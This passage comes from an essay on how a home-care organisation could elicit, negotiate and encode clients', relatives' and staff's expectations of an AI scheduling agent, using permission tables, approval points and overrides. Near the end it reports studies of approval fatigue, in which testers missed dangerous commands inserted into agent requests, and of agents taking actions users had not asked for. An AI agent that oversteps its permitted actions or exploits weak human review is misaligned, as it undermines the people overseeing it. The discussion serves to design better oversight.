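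Respondents wanted to delegate more if they trusted the AI agent, had already used AI for the task, or expected to save money. They wanted to delegate less if they worried that automation would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling. Privacy concerns differed considerably between domains but did not predict how much respondents wanted to delegate once the researchers took the other factors into account. Because respondents answered everything in one survey, the results cannot establish cause and effect. For example, trying AI for a task may make people more willing to delegate it, but they may also have tried it because they were already willing.

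Respondents who wanted the AI to do at least a little also described in their own words how it should do the task. They asked for assistance or collaboration in 66.2% of the 2,156 usable answers and for the AI to carry out the task itself in 48.0%; 25.6% of answers included both requests. For appointment scheduling, respondents wanted the AI to carry out the task in 76.8% of answers. One respondent wanted it to find and coordinate available times but ask for approval before confirming an appointment.

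Wheeler and colleagues conclude from answers like this one that people often want to delegate the execution of a task while keeping final authority over important decisions. The distinction is useful because a question about "how much" the AI should do mixes the two. But the survey does not establish how common this preference is. Only 8.8% of the answers explicitly kept review, approval, override or the final decision for a person. Many other respondents may have taken this for granted, as Garfinkel's work would suggest, or may not have cared. Respondents who wanted no AI at all were not asked the question.

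The sample was also unusually comfortable with AI. More than half of the respondents used language models at least daily, and 62% viewed AI positively. Fewer than one in ten were 55 or older, so the survey provides little evidence about home-care clients. The scenarios were hypothetical, and Wheeler and colleagues note that people's preferences may change when they experience a system's real errors and benefits.

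The organisation could not learn what to do in one client's home from a survey, even one with a perfect sample. Respondents judge a task as if they were delegating it for themselves, whereas the daughter would like an agent to watch her mother. A survey would not show that the care worker already knows about the pill before church, that the client trusts her to keep quiet about it, or, in a workplace, who takes the blame for a missed visit. Respondents also answer without hearing each other's reasons, which they would hear in a deliberative poll. The organisation can still use survey results to decide what to ask about. The figures for mental health, for example, are a good reason to ask clients early whether they want the agent to comfort them when they are lonely.

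### What developers have already settled

Developers have usually shaped some of the client's expectations before anyone asks her about them. For *From Rights to Rites*, Vishwarupe, Fléchais and colleagues (2026) interviewed 33 designers, developers and researchers who worked on smart-home products at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, mostly for markets in India and Britain. In the title, "rights" means the organisation's legal duties, policies and safety standards, and "rites" means a household's customs of care, privacy, hierarchy and respect. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that developers shape people's expectations through default settings, the tone of messages, what the system discloses, and the limits on its initiative.

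One interviewee said that a team had to announce recordings to comply with policy, but softened the announcements so they would not interrupt conversation. The interviewee thought ethics "should still feel polite". This is considerate, but an announcement that people barely notice also gives them less reason to think they could refuse the recording.

The interviewees knew that the same behaviour could seem caring in one home and intrusive in another, so they adjusted the system's tone and timing and gave people ways to refuse. To protect the household's sense of agency, they limited what the system could do by itself, made its actions reversible and required explicit permission. After a launch, they watched for hesitation, long silences and people abandoning a feature as possible signs of discomfort. These signs are hard to interpret, because a client who stops answering the agent may be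 offended, ill or content to let it work alone.

All of this comes from practitioners, who may be wrong about what happens in people's homes. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt developers' intuitions. For 171 work tasks, 202 American workers rated the traits they would want in an AI system, and 197 developers rated the traits they would design for. Developers favoured polite, strict and imaginative systems, while workers preferred straightforward, tolerant and practical ones. For example, a strict scheduling agent might treat a care worker's detour as an error, while a tolerant one would let it pass.

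The developers rated their intentions for tasks they might never have worked on, so the survey does not show that actual products have the wrong traits. Ranjit and colleagues also used language models to simulate ratings for 10,131 tasks, after checking that the models' ratings agreed moderately to highly with the human ones. The simulated ratings may help researchers compare occupations, but they are not based on first-hand experience of doing the work.

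Defaults shape what people expect, so they can distort the results of any method for finding out those expectations. If the home-care agent has been sending alerts to relatives for three months, clients may say they expect this, but that could be an adaptive preference. The organisation should list the defaults, standard messages and limits on initiative before it talks to anyone. It could then describe two versions of the agent to each client, one that alerts relatives unless she objects and one that alerts them only if she has asked it to. If she accepts whichever version she hears first, she probably has no firm expectation yet, and the facilitator should talk through a few concrete cases with her before writing anything down.

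### Recording an expectation

The organisation needs to write down what it learns in a common form, or it will not be able to compare the client's reaction to a story with the coordinator's behaviour in a trial. Each record should name the person who holds the expectation, and five further entries are enough in most cases: the situation, the action, who decides, the reason and any exception. For the home-care agent, the first records might look like this:

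| Whose expectation | Situation | Action | Who decides | Reason | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | She skips a pill before church | The agent tells her daughter | The client | The pill makes her dizzy, and she knows what she is doing | She has also missed the next day's pill |
| Daughter | Her mother misses any pill | The agent tells the daughter | The daughter, who wants to hear at once | She lives too far away to notice a problem herself | Not yet asked |
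| Care worker | Two clients want an early visit | The agent changes the order of the round | The care worker | She knows who cannot get up without help | A client has a hospital appointment |
| Coordinator | A care worker calls in sick | The agent moves the visits | The agent, without approval | Telephoning everyone takes all morning | A client would get no visit that day |

The situation should be specific enough for the person to recognise it. "When something seems wrong" is too vague. The action should be one thing the agent does, so that the client can accept a reminder to herself but refuse a message to her daughter. "Who decides" should name the person or agent who makes the decision, not whoever carries it out, since people may want to delegate the work but keep the decision.

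The reason for an answer is worth recording even when the answer seems obvious. The daughter wants alerts because she has no other way to tell when her mother is in trouble, and she might be satisfied if someone nearby could tell. To find exceptions, the facilitator can ask when the rule would be wrong, and use a scenario or a card if the person can't think of any. If nobody has asked about exceptions yet, writing "not yet asked" is better than leaving a blank, which a programmer might take to mean there are none.

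The organisation should also record how it learned of each expectation, whether from an answer, a reaction to a story, or what the person did in a trial. If the coordinator says the agent can move visits without approval but then checks every change, both facts belong in the record until she has had a chance to explain.

Sharing the records can itself take a decision away from someone. The first row contains what the client does not want her daughter to know, so the facilitator should read it back to the client and let her choose who else may see it.

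## Negotiating when expectations conflict

The client's and her daughter's records conflict. The client thinks she decides whether anyone hears about it when she skips a pill before church, while her daughter wants to know at once. The agent cannot satisfy both, so the two women have to negotiate. A facilitator should first find out what kind of disagreement they have, because each kind needs a different response.

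### What people disagree about

Thys, Gutierrez Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating AI Boundaries Through Participatory Futuring*, distinguish three kinds of conflict, which they adapt from Donald Schön and Martin Rein's work on policy disputes. All three occur in the home-care case:

| What people disagree about | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | The client and the coordinator both want reliable visits, but the client cares more about a fixed time and the coordinator about nobody missing out. | Look for a better design. |
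| The purpose of the activity | The daughter thinks home care should keep her mother safe. Her mother thinks it should let her live as she likes. | Make a provisional agreement that lets both keep their views. |
| Who may decide | The care worker and the coordinator both claim the order of the morning round. | Settle explicitly who has the power. |

An organisation that mistakes one kind of conflict for another can waste a lot of work. It might improve the agent's route planning until the agent proposes exactly the round the care worker would have chosen, and she would still object because she wanted to choose it herself. Or it might spend two evenings discussing what old people need when an extra care worker on Mondays would have ended the dispute.

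The facilitator can ask each person whether they would still object if they got the result they wanted but someone else had decided it. If so, the dispute is at least partly about authority. The facilitator can also ask whether they would still disagree if there were plenty of staff and time. If they would, they probably have different ideas of what home care is for. Many disputes have more than one cause. The daughter worries about her mother's safety, and she may also resent that the care worker knows more about her mother than she does.

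Whoever classifies the dispute gains some power by doing so. A coordinator who runs the meeting may be tempted to treat the care worker's claim to her round as a scheduling preference, since the organisation can satisfy a preference without giving up any control. The facilitator should therefore tell participants how the dispute has been classified and let them object.

### Participatory Boundary Negotiation

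Diagnosis is one of four stages in Participatory Boundary Negotiation, a method Thys and colleagues propose for disagreements about what AI may do, under what conditions, and who decides. They illustrate the method with a hypothetical example of AI-assisted grading at a university, and no students or instructors have tried it in that setting.

In stage 0, the first stage, students, instructors and administrators map how the university assesses work now and who has authority over it. They can also document their past experiences with technology. They then help write the scenarios for the next stage, so that the researchers don't impose their own idea of what matters.

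In stage 1, participants consider four futures, based on a scheme by the futurist Jim Dator. In "Continued Growth", AI grades every assignment. In "Collapse", the university has banned AI grading after incidents of bias. In "Discipline", review boards approve each use. In "Transformation", each department sets its own limits. Participants might act out these futures or try a prototype. The futures are meant to provoke people into stating fears and limits they would otherwise keep to themselves. In the example, instructors fear losing their skills, students worry about fairness, and administrators want a system that scales.

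Participants may feel steered towards "Transformation" because it closely resembles the result the method aims for and the other three futures are more extreme. A facilitator could reduce this risk by including drawbacks of "Transformation", such as a student facing opposite rules from two departments.

Stage 2 is to diagnose each conflict. Thys and colleagues expect that the university can resolve the disagreement over whether to use AI for objective but not subjective grading. Participants also disagree about whether assessment should develop students' judgement or measure their competence, which is a conflict about purpose, and about who sets the limits on AI in teaching, which is a conflict about authority.

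In stage 3, mixed groups sort cards that describe possible uses of AI. Green means permitted, yellow means permitted under conditions, and red means prohibited.

| Task on the card | Colour | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| AI grades multiple-choice questions | Green | None |
| AI suggests feedback on essays | Yellow | An instructor reviews the feedback and can override it, and students know that AI was involved |
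| AI produces final grades | Red for some participants, yellow for others | The group documents its disagreement |

The cards are "boundary objects", which people with different views can use together without agreeing on what they mean. An administrator who wants faster grading and an instructor who wants to develop students' judgement can both put the essay card on yellow, as long as they agree on the conditions. They still have to spell those conditions out. The graders in Faas and colleagues' workshops all accepted that a human had to oversee the points, but disagreed about what that person should check.

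The card for final grades is harder because the university has to issue grades at the end of term whether or not the group agrees. Those who want a ban get their way if the university treats a divided card as red, and the others get theirs if it treats the card as yellow. The mandate should specify how to treat a divided card before anyone starts sorting.

Thys and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee fair results if power remains unequal. It also requires an organisation willing to let people contest its use of AI. *Scaffolding the Scaffold*, a later paper from the same group (Thys, Dirkx and colleagues, 2026), proposes limits on generative AI that loosen as a student becomes more competent and may tighten again for assessments. It suggests boundary negotiation as a way to study how teachers and students should set these limits, but does not report a trial either. Designers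 have used card sorting and scenarios for years, so the individual steps are probably workable, but nobody has yet shown that the whole sequence handles conflict better than an ordinary meeting.

### Four responses to a conflict of values

The Delft white paper by van de Poel and colleagues describes four strategies for designers who face conflicting values: optimising, satisficing, respecification and innovation. Designers can try all four on the dispute about the missed pill.

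Optimising means putting the values on a common scale and choosing the design with the highest total, as in cost-benefit analysis. Suppose the client skips 50 pills a year and is in real trouble on one of those occasions. The organisation awards 10 points if the daughter hears about the trouble and deducts 1 point for each of the 49 unwanted messages. Alerting the daughter every time then scores 10 − 49 = −39, which is worse than the 0 for never alerting her. If hearing about the trouble is worth 100 points, the same policy scores 51. The result depends on how many points hearing about the trouble is worth, and the client and her daughter disagree about that number.

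Satisficing means setting a minimum for each value and accepting a design that meets every minimum. The client's minimum might be that nobody is told when she skips just one pill, and her daughter's that she is told within two days if her mother stops taking them. An alert after the second missed pill in a row meets both. The client has already named this exception herself, but her daughter, who wanted to be told immediately, would have to accept the delay.

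In respecification, designers look for another adequate interpretation of a value. The daughter has taken safety to mean that she hears about every missed pill, because she lives too far away to notice a problem. If safety means that somebody competent notices, the agent could tell the care worker, who already knows about the dizziness. This strategy is easy to abuse. The organisation could decide that privacy means keeping information within the family, and the conflict would seem resolved while the client lost what she cared about. The client should therefore judge whether a new interpretation of her privacy is adequate.

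Innovation avoids the conflict with a new design. The client could press a button every morning to let her daughter know she is up and well, without mentioning pills. It is also worth asking her doctor whether she could take the pill after church, which would need no new technology.

Thys and colleagues criticise value sensitive design, the method these strategies belong to, for assuming that better requirements can reconcile conflicts. The criticism is fair for disputes about authority, since a well-designed button does not settle who may decide. It is less convincing for disputes about purpose, because the client and her daughter could use the button for years while disagreeing about whether an old woman should live alone.

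### Why an average may suit nobody

Averaging people's preferences can produce a level of autonomy that nobody chose. Suppose a larger home-care organisation asks ten people which level of autonomy the agent should have when it moves a visit. Five clients choose level 1, where a person makes the change and the agent only helps. Five coordinators choose level 5, where the agent moves visits unsupervised. The mean is (5 × 1 + 5 × 5) / 10 = 3.

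Nobody asked for level 3, in which the agent plans the change and consults people about it. The coordinators would spend the morning answering its questions, and the clients could comment on a new time but not set it.

The mean has little meaning because the levels are labels for different roles, not amounts. Relabeling the highest level from 5 to 10 would keep the levels in the same order but change the mean to 5.5, which falls between the two highest levels.

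Asking for reasons is more useful. The clients may have been thinking of the day when breakfast came two hours late, while the coordinators may have been thinking of all the ten-minute changes they make by telephone. A rule based on the length of the change may suit both groups. The agent could move a visit by up to 30 minutes by itself, but would need the client's consent for anything longer. If 160 of its 200 changes a month are 30 minutes or less, the coordinators avoid most of their calls, and the clients decide about the 40 changes that would disrupt much of their morning. A client who cannot get to the toilet alone may find even 20 minutes too long, so she would need an exception.

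Averaging can treat a minority even worse when a system applies the result repeatedly. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that rank options by a weighted sum of their features. In the worst case, a majority and a minority want opposite weights. For example, 60% of clients might want early visits to go to people who live near the office (a weight of 1 for nearness), and 40% to people who live far away (a weight of −1). The average weight is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2. Only the order of the scores matters, and a weight of 0.2 produces the same order as a weight of 1, so the minority doesn't get its way in any comparison.

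Baharav and colleagues propose the angular mean, which treats each person's set of weights as a direction and finds the direction that minimises the squared angles to all of them. They prove that over time every group agrees with at least its own share of the comparisons, so a group with 40% of the people would agree with at least 40% of the comparisons. For the proof, they assume that the options' features are spread evenly in all directions.

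A proportional share is a reasonable aim for dividing up early visits, where some clients have to wait. It would not be enough for deciding who hears about the client's pills. If she is entitled to make that decision, a rule that follows her wishes 40% of the time still violates her autonomy the rest of the time.

### Consensus

The client and her daughter's relationship will continue after the meeting, so finding a rule that both accept is worth some time. They might agree on an alert after two missed pills within an hour. Consensus also protects each of them from being outvoted, which matters when one person bears most of the consequences.

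Requiring consensus favours whoever is content with the present arrangement, since that person can block any change. People may also say they agree because they are tired or need a lift home. Consensus is much harder to reach among forty clients, some of whom have never met.

### Voting with learned weights

A vote can end a dispute without changing anyone's mind. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt to build voting into an algorithm. The researchers worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. Shops and other donors offer it food that is about to expire. Its dispatchers choose a recipient organisation, such as a food pantry, and volunteers drive the food there. The dispatchers often chose for convenience, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending more food where need was greatest might mean longer drives,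 so the researchers asked the people involved how an algorithm should balance need against distance.

The 23 participants were staff of the charity, volunteers, donors and employees of recipient organisations. Each answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two invented organisations should get a donation. A program used the answers to learn how much weight each participant gave to factors such as travel time, poverty and the date of the last donation. Participants could also write their own scoring rule. Of the 15 who completed every session, ten felt that the learned model represented them better and five preferred their own rule.

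For each new donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. With *m* options, the option in position *k* gets *m* − *k* points. For example, if one model ranks three pantries A, B, C and another ranks them B, C, A, then B wins with three points, ahead of A with two and C with one, because neither model ranks B last.

All but one participant thought some groups should have more influence than others. On average they gave 46% of the votes to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Since only three staff members took part, each of their votes counted about five times as much as a recipient organisation's. Participants justified the staff's share by saying that staff knew the whole operation, but it also gave the most influence to the organisation that would run the system.

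The researchers then ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. According to *WeBuildAI*, the half of recipient organisations that got the least would have received about 20% of donations, compared with about 5% under the dispatchers. The median trip would have been slightly shorter, at 5.5 miles instead of 6.15. These are good results, but the charity had not yet used the algorithm. The design also left the final choice to a dispatcher, who would see the twelve highest-ranked organisations.

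The way researchers asked the questions affected what people wanted. One staff member emphasised poverty and income when she wrote her own rule, but travel time when she compared pairs of organisations, because the pairs reminded her of daily work. She chose the model learned from her comparisons because she found it more realistic. If she had done only one of the two exercises, the researchers might have recorded a different vote.

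Participants generally found the algorithm fair, and many thought better of the charity afterwards. One volunteer trusted the charity less, because she had seen how little weight its staff gave to poverty, income and access to food. The people who ate the food did not vote. The researchers thought these people knew too little about the delivery process, and the charity had no contact details for them, so employees of the recipient organisations represented their interests.

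*WeBuildAI* is mainly evidence about conflicts over priorities, since all participants wanted need and efficiency to count but disagreed about the balance. The researchers left open how the method would work if opinions were polarised. Baharav and colleagues later compared five ways of combining preferences on three datasets, including the one from *WeBuildAI*, and found that people's weights were fairly similar and every method did well. The methods differed clearly only when the data were altered to increase disagreement. If clients disagreed about whether an agent should watch for missed pills at all, learned weights would not help much, because a vote would only show how many people were on each side.

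### Bargaining between organised parties

Workers who have a union can also bargain, and they can stop working if the employer refuses. The Writers Guild of America, which represents American film and television writers, did both in 2023. It wanted to stop studios from using AI to write scripts or training it on members' work, as Techdirt's *The Writers' Strike Makes Sense; Their Demands About AI, However, Do Not* (2023) reported. The studios rejected the proposal on scripts and offered annual meetings about the technology instead, according to the National Law Review's *Automating Entertainment* (2023). The strike, which was also about pay and staffing, lasted 148 days, according to the Rutgers School of Management and Labor Relations.

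The Writers Guild of America's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page for members, explains what the guild got:

| Question | The guild's opening demand | The 2023 contract |
|---|---|---|
| May AI write scripts? | No | AI is not a writer, and nothing it produces counts as literary material. A writer may use AI if the company consents, but the company cannot require it. |
| May AI text be source material? | No | A company may give a writer unpublished AI text, but must disclose it. The text does not count as source material for credits or reduce the writer's pay. |
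| May companies train AI on scripts? | No | The guild reserves the right to argue that the contract or other law forbids it. |

The rule about using AI gives each side a veto, since writers can refuse to use it and need the company's permission if they want to. The two sides could agree on this without agreeing on whether AI is good for writing. They did not agree at all on training AI, but the writers went back to work.

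The current contract runs from May 2026 to May 2030. According to the Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA*, it keeps the earlier protections and requires companies to notify the guild in writing if they license writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system. The guild can then request a discussion of the licence, including any payment for writers. This is much less than the ban the guild had wanted. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the summary "fairly light" on AI. There was no strike this time, and Fortune (2026) reported that the two sides reached a tentative deal after about three weeks. The guild's summary describes its health fund as a key focus of the talks, so the guild may have had less bargaining power to use on AI.

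In June 2026, American actors ratified a four-year contract that their leaders say protects them against synthetic performers. *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (SAG-AFTRA, 2026), in the union's magazine, reports that 91.42% of returned ballots were in favour. *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026) puts turnout at only about 19% of eligible members, so about 17% of all eligible members voted for the contract. Members who did not vote may have been content to let the union decide, but the vote reveals little about what they expect from AI.

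Home-care workers could bargain for a clause like the writers', under which the organisation must tell them when the agent has set their rounds and cannot discipline them for changing them. Clients are in a weaker position because they usually have no union, and those who refuse care in protest mostly harm themselves. A bargain between the organisation and its workers could even leave clients worse off, for example by letting care workers start their rounds later.

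### Lasting disagreement or reasoned agreement

The writers' contract left a serious argument open, which some theorists consider a normal part of democracy. Thys and colleagues base their method on agonistic negotiation, an idea they take from the political theorist Chantal Mouffe and the design scholar Carl DiSalvo. On this view, reasoning cannot resolve every conflict, consensus is not required, and people can remain legitimate adversaries without trying to get rid of their differences.

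Agonistic negotiation is attractive mainly because of how it treats the person who loses. If a meeting has to end in consensus, a client who still objects is holding everyone up, so she will probably give in, and the minutes will record that everybody agreed. In an agonistic negotiation, she can lose the decision and still oppose it, and the organisation cannot later claim that she wanted the alerts.

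Those who favour reasoned agreement want a decision about someone's life to rest on more than who got their way. Van de Poel, for example, proposes that people examine together whether they have good reasons for their values. Discussing reasons can also change people's minds. The daughter might drop her demand for immediate alerts if her mother chose to tell her about the dizziness.

Reasoned agreement also provides grounds for excluding some demands. *WeBuildAI* mentions "public reason" as a possible limit on voting, which would require an algorithm's behaviour to be justifiable by principles everyone accepts. If several clients wanted the agent never to send them a foreign care worker, the organisation could refuse to count those votes. Agonistic negotiation needs a similar limit, because it protects only *legitimate* adversaries and someone has to decide who they are. The two approaches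 therefore differ less than their supporters suggest, although an agonist would insist that the limit stay open to dispute.

Negotiation that demands reasons and agonistic negotiation both have trouble with unequal power. Demanding reasons restrains the coordinator, who cannot simply say that she runs the office. But it also favours people who are used to arguing in meetings, and the client may end up defending a wish for privacy that she should not have to defend. Agonistic negotiation brings the conflict into the open without asking her to justify herself, but the organisation can still record her objection every month and keep the agent running.

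People with little power are often heard only after the damage is done. *Designing for Proactive Accountability* (Katzman, Green and Dillahunt, 2026), which draws lessons from Detroit's food sovereignty movement, criticizes institutions for governing new technologies this way. A right that applies beforehand, such as a rule in the mandate that the agent sends no messages to relatives until the client consents, would protect her better. She could then take part in either kind of negotiation without having to win the argument. The writers had comparable power because productions needed their scripts.

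### Recording dissent

The organisation should write down what people did not accept along with what they agreed. For each rule, it can record who objects, what they wanted instead and why:

| Rule for now | Who objects | What they wanted | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent tells the daughter after two missed pills in a row | The daughter | A message after every missed pill | Two days is a long time if her mother has fallen |
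| The agent moves visits by up to 30 minutes without asking | One client | A question before any change | Her sister telephones at nine, and she wants to be dressed by then |
| The care worker sets the order of her round | The coordinator | The office sets the order | She has to answer for late visits |

The people who object should check how their objection is recorded, because a facilitator who wants the meeting to look successful may soften the wording. They should also decide who can read the record.

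People's reasons for their expectations often point to a better rule. In the first row, the daughter's underlying worry seems to be falls, and a message about pills is a poor way to detect them. An exception for one client could resolve the second conflict. The third is about authority, so a new feature or more data probably won't resolve it.

A system can also make dissent visible to the people using it. In *WeBuildAI*, the dispatcher's screen showed each group's average ranking of an organisation. One staff member said she would not base a decision on this alone, but might use it to choose between two similar organisations. *Komitee Equal Shares*, the project in which Winterthur residents distributed grants, gave each participant a receipt showing how the voting method had allocated their share of the budget. A home-care organisation that let clients vote on visiting times could tell each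 client how often the schedule had matched their ranking.

The programmers will work from the first column of the record, so it has to contain a definite rule for every situation, including those the people concerned are still arguing about.

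## Turning an agreement into system behaviour

The client and her daughter have agreed for now that the agent will tell the daughter after two missed pills in a row. Two programmers could build different agents from this rule. If a client takes medicine morning and evening, one agent might alert a relative after a single day of missed pills, while the other would wait for a second day. The client meant two days, since the exception she named was for also missing the next day's pill. The programmers will have to guess this unless someone tells them.

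### Values, norms and requirements

Value sensitive design is a way to translate what people care about into what a programmer builds. *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* (Umbrello and van de Poel, 2021) describes its three kinds of investigation. Conceptual work clarifies the values and the trade-offs between them. Empirical work identifies the stakeholders and how they understand and rank those values. Technical work examines how current technology affects the values and how a new design could support them. Designers can do the three in any order and should repeat them as they learn more.

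AI studies rarely report repeating these investigations. Of the 37 that Cociancig and Heuer reviewed, 21 included all three kinds, but only one described repeating any of them. Autonomy was the most common value, addressed in 17 studies, so at most one of those 17 reported repeating an investigation.

For the step from values to requirements, van de Poel proposes a "values hierarchy" with three layers. The value is at the top. Below it are norms, which set out what respecting or pursuing the value means in a particular context, and at the bottom are design requirements. Two relations connect the layers. On the way down, a norm specifies a value and a requirement specifies a norm. On the way up, a requirement is there for the sake of a norm, and a norm for the sake of a value. A full chain for the missed pill might look like this:

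- **Value:** the client's autonomy.
- **Norm:** the client decides who hears about a missed pill, unless she misses her pills two days running.
- **Requirement 1:** a day counts as missed if that day's compartment of the pill dispenser is still closed at midnight.
- **Requirement 2:** after one missed day, the agent reminds the client and contacts nobody else.
- **Requirement 3:** after two missed days in a row, the agent sends the daughter one message and the client a copy.
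- **Requirement 4:** the daughter cannot look up the pill record herself.

Checking at midnight is a design choice, since a check at noon would count a pill the client takes after church as missed. The fourth requirement is easy to forget, but without it the daughter could read everything on her phone even if the agent stayed quiet.

Working upwards helps find requirements that nobody agreed to. Suppose a programmer notices that the agent stores the dispenser's opening times for two years and asks what purpose this serves. Counting two missed days requires only a few days of data. If nobody can name another norm that the remaining data serve, the agent should delete them.

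People can also support the same requirement for different reasons, which Van de Poel calls an "overlapping consensus", a term he borrows from the philosopher John Rawls. The client wants a copy of each message to know what others hear about her, while her daughter wants her to have one because she dislikes going behind her mother's back.

Another technique from value sensitive design sorts features into "flows", which most or all stakeholders want, and "dams", which some strongly oppose. Designers usually include the flows and avoid the dams. The copy to the client is a flow. The timing of the message is harder because the client strongly opposes an immediate alert and her daughter strongly opposes a delay, so both options are dams.

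Umbrello and van de Poel also treat values that a design should respect as constraints, which it must always meet, and values that it should promote as criteria, which it should meet as far as possible. In this case, keeping quiet after one missed day is a constraint, while reducing late visits is a criterion. If programmers gave both a score and told the agent to maximise the total, it might speak up after one missed day whenever the daughter's help would get the schedule back on time.

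Their worked example is Corona Datenspende, an app that let Germans donate health data from their smartwatches during the COVID-19 pandemic. They translated the value of preventing harm into norms about privacy and fairness, and then translated those norms into technical requirements. They did this themselves, after the app's release, so the example illustrates the hierarchy but doesn't test whether stakeholders would accept the translation.

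### The permission table

The organisation can collect the requirements in a table that programmers can implement and participants can check. The most important entries are approval points, where the agent must stop until a named person agrees, and overrides, which let a person stop, change or reverse what the agent does. The table uses Feng and colleagues' levels of autonomy, which run from 1 (a person directs everything) to 5 (the agent acts alone).

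| Action | Level | Condition | Approval point | Override | Who is told | Who may change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder medicine | 4 | Less than a week's supply left; same medicine and dose | Client | Client cancels before the pharmacy sends it | Client, care worker | Client |
| Move a visit by up to 30 minutes | 5 | Client has no exception; everyone still gets a visit | None | Care worker or coordinator restores the old time | Client, care worker | Clients and coordinator together |
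| Move a visit by more than 30 minutes | 4 | Care worker is ill or delayed | Client | Client withdraws consent before the care worker sets out | Client, care worker, coordinator | Clients and coordinator together |
| Change the order of a round | 1 | Care worker asks for suggestions | None; the care worker makes the change | Not needed | Coordinator | Care workers and coordinator together |
| Report missed pills to the daughter | 5 | Two missed days in a row | None | Client pauses messages for up to a week | Client, daughter | Client, after telling her daughter |

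Because each action has its own level, people don't have to argue about how autonomous the agent should be as a whole. With this table, they can also reverse a single moved visit without shutting down the agent, whereas level 5 in Feng and colleagues' scheme leaves the user only an emergency off-switch.

The last column deserves as much attention as the others. If the client needed her daughter's agreement to change the rule about messages, the daughter could stop her from making them private again. If the column were blank, whoever had the administrator's password would decide.

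The organisation also has to decide what happens when an approver doesn't answer. For example, a client who is in the bath can't agree to a later breakfast. If the agent treats her silence as consent, it has moved from level 4 to level 5, so the coordinator should telephone her instead.

### How many approvals are too many

If every row has an approval point, people who approve all day stop looking closely, which researchers and developers call approval fatigue. In an invented example, the agent takes 50 actions a week on one care worker's round and gets 2% of them wrong, which is one error a week. If people have to approve all 50, they tire and catch 40% of the errors, so 0.6 a week get through.

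Now suppose they approve only the 8 consequential actions, such as orders for medicine, and catch 80% of the errors in them because they have time to look. Another 12 actions are easy to undo, and people reverse half of the wrong ones. The remaining 30 run freely.

| Actions | Errors made per week | Errors that remain if people approve all 50 | Errors that remain if people approve only 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
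| 8 consequential | 0.16 | 0.096 | 0.032 |
| 12 easy to undo | 0.24 | 0.144 | 0.120 |
| 30 others | 0.60 | 0.360 | 0.600 |
| All 50 | 1.00 | 0.600 | 0.752 |

Approving fewer actions lets more errors through in total but cuts the consequential ones by two thirds. Over a year, the round would have about three fewer consequential errors and eleven more small ones. This is worthwhile if a consequential error is at least 3.4 times as bad as a small one (0.216 / 0.064).

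The staff should not judge this alone, since they save much of the approval work while the clients are affected by most of the errors. Clients can judge it if the organisation describes the errors in concrete terms, such as three wrong orders for medicine against eleven late breakfasts. They also need a say in which actions count as consequential. Even short delays for the client who cannot get to the toilet alone belong among the 8.

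The example assumes that people with fewer approvals to give will check each one much better, and the evidence for that is mixed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an article by an AI company about its programming agent, reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers caught it 13.6% of the time overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

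Fatigue therefore made a difference, but even fresh testers missed most of the dangerous commands. In the invented example, raising the catch rate from 5% to 17% would reduce consequential errors only from 0.152 to 0.133 a week. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a client waiting for her medicine. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was replacing most requests with an automated check.

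In ordinary use, people approved 97% of the agent's individual requests but rejected 39% of the plans it presented. Most individual requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But the contrast suggests that people engage more with a plan than with a long series of steps. A coordinator might notice more if she reviewed the whole morning's changes together.

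Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested something close to a permission table. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants in one group had to approve each action, while a model reviewed the actions for a second group. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

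The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the third group blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than the first. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. People in this group had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through. Fewer requests did not make them more careful, though the reason for the difference between the groups is uncertain because Yan compared whole designs.

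This matters to anyone filling in the table, because "ask" is an easy compromise when a group can't agree. If the client already knows that her daughter should never hear about a single missed pill, the table should forbid the message. An approval point would make her refuse the message every Sunday, and she could eventually approve it by mistake.

The wording of a request also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents that handle files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the request had given them too little information, often because it displayed a command rather than its effect. Because these are all reports of trouble, they don't show how often approval works. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that a request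 should also indicate whether people can recover from the action. A client can judge "Breakfast at 9:40 instead of 8:15; you can change this until 8:00" much more easily than "Move visit 4417 to slot 9".

According to the same study, repeated approval should not be treated as a preference, because practitioners clicked through familiar requests out of habit or under pressure to deliver. If an agent concluded from a busy coordinator's clicks that she no longer wanted to be asked, it would be mistaking her exhaustion for a preference.

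*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends organisational remedies, such as rotating people between tasks, having them regularly do the work without AI, and keeping approval away from anyone who benefits from it. A coordinator with a gap in the schedule benefits when a client accepts a later visit, so she shouldn't be able to accept it on the client's behalf. In a small office there may be nobody else to ask, which is another reason to keep the list of decisions that need approval short.

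The organisation can also measure its own catch rate instead of assuming 80%. It could tell approvers that it will occasionally insert wrong proposals, then count how many they stop before the proposals take effect.

### Overrides that end by themselves

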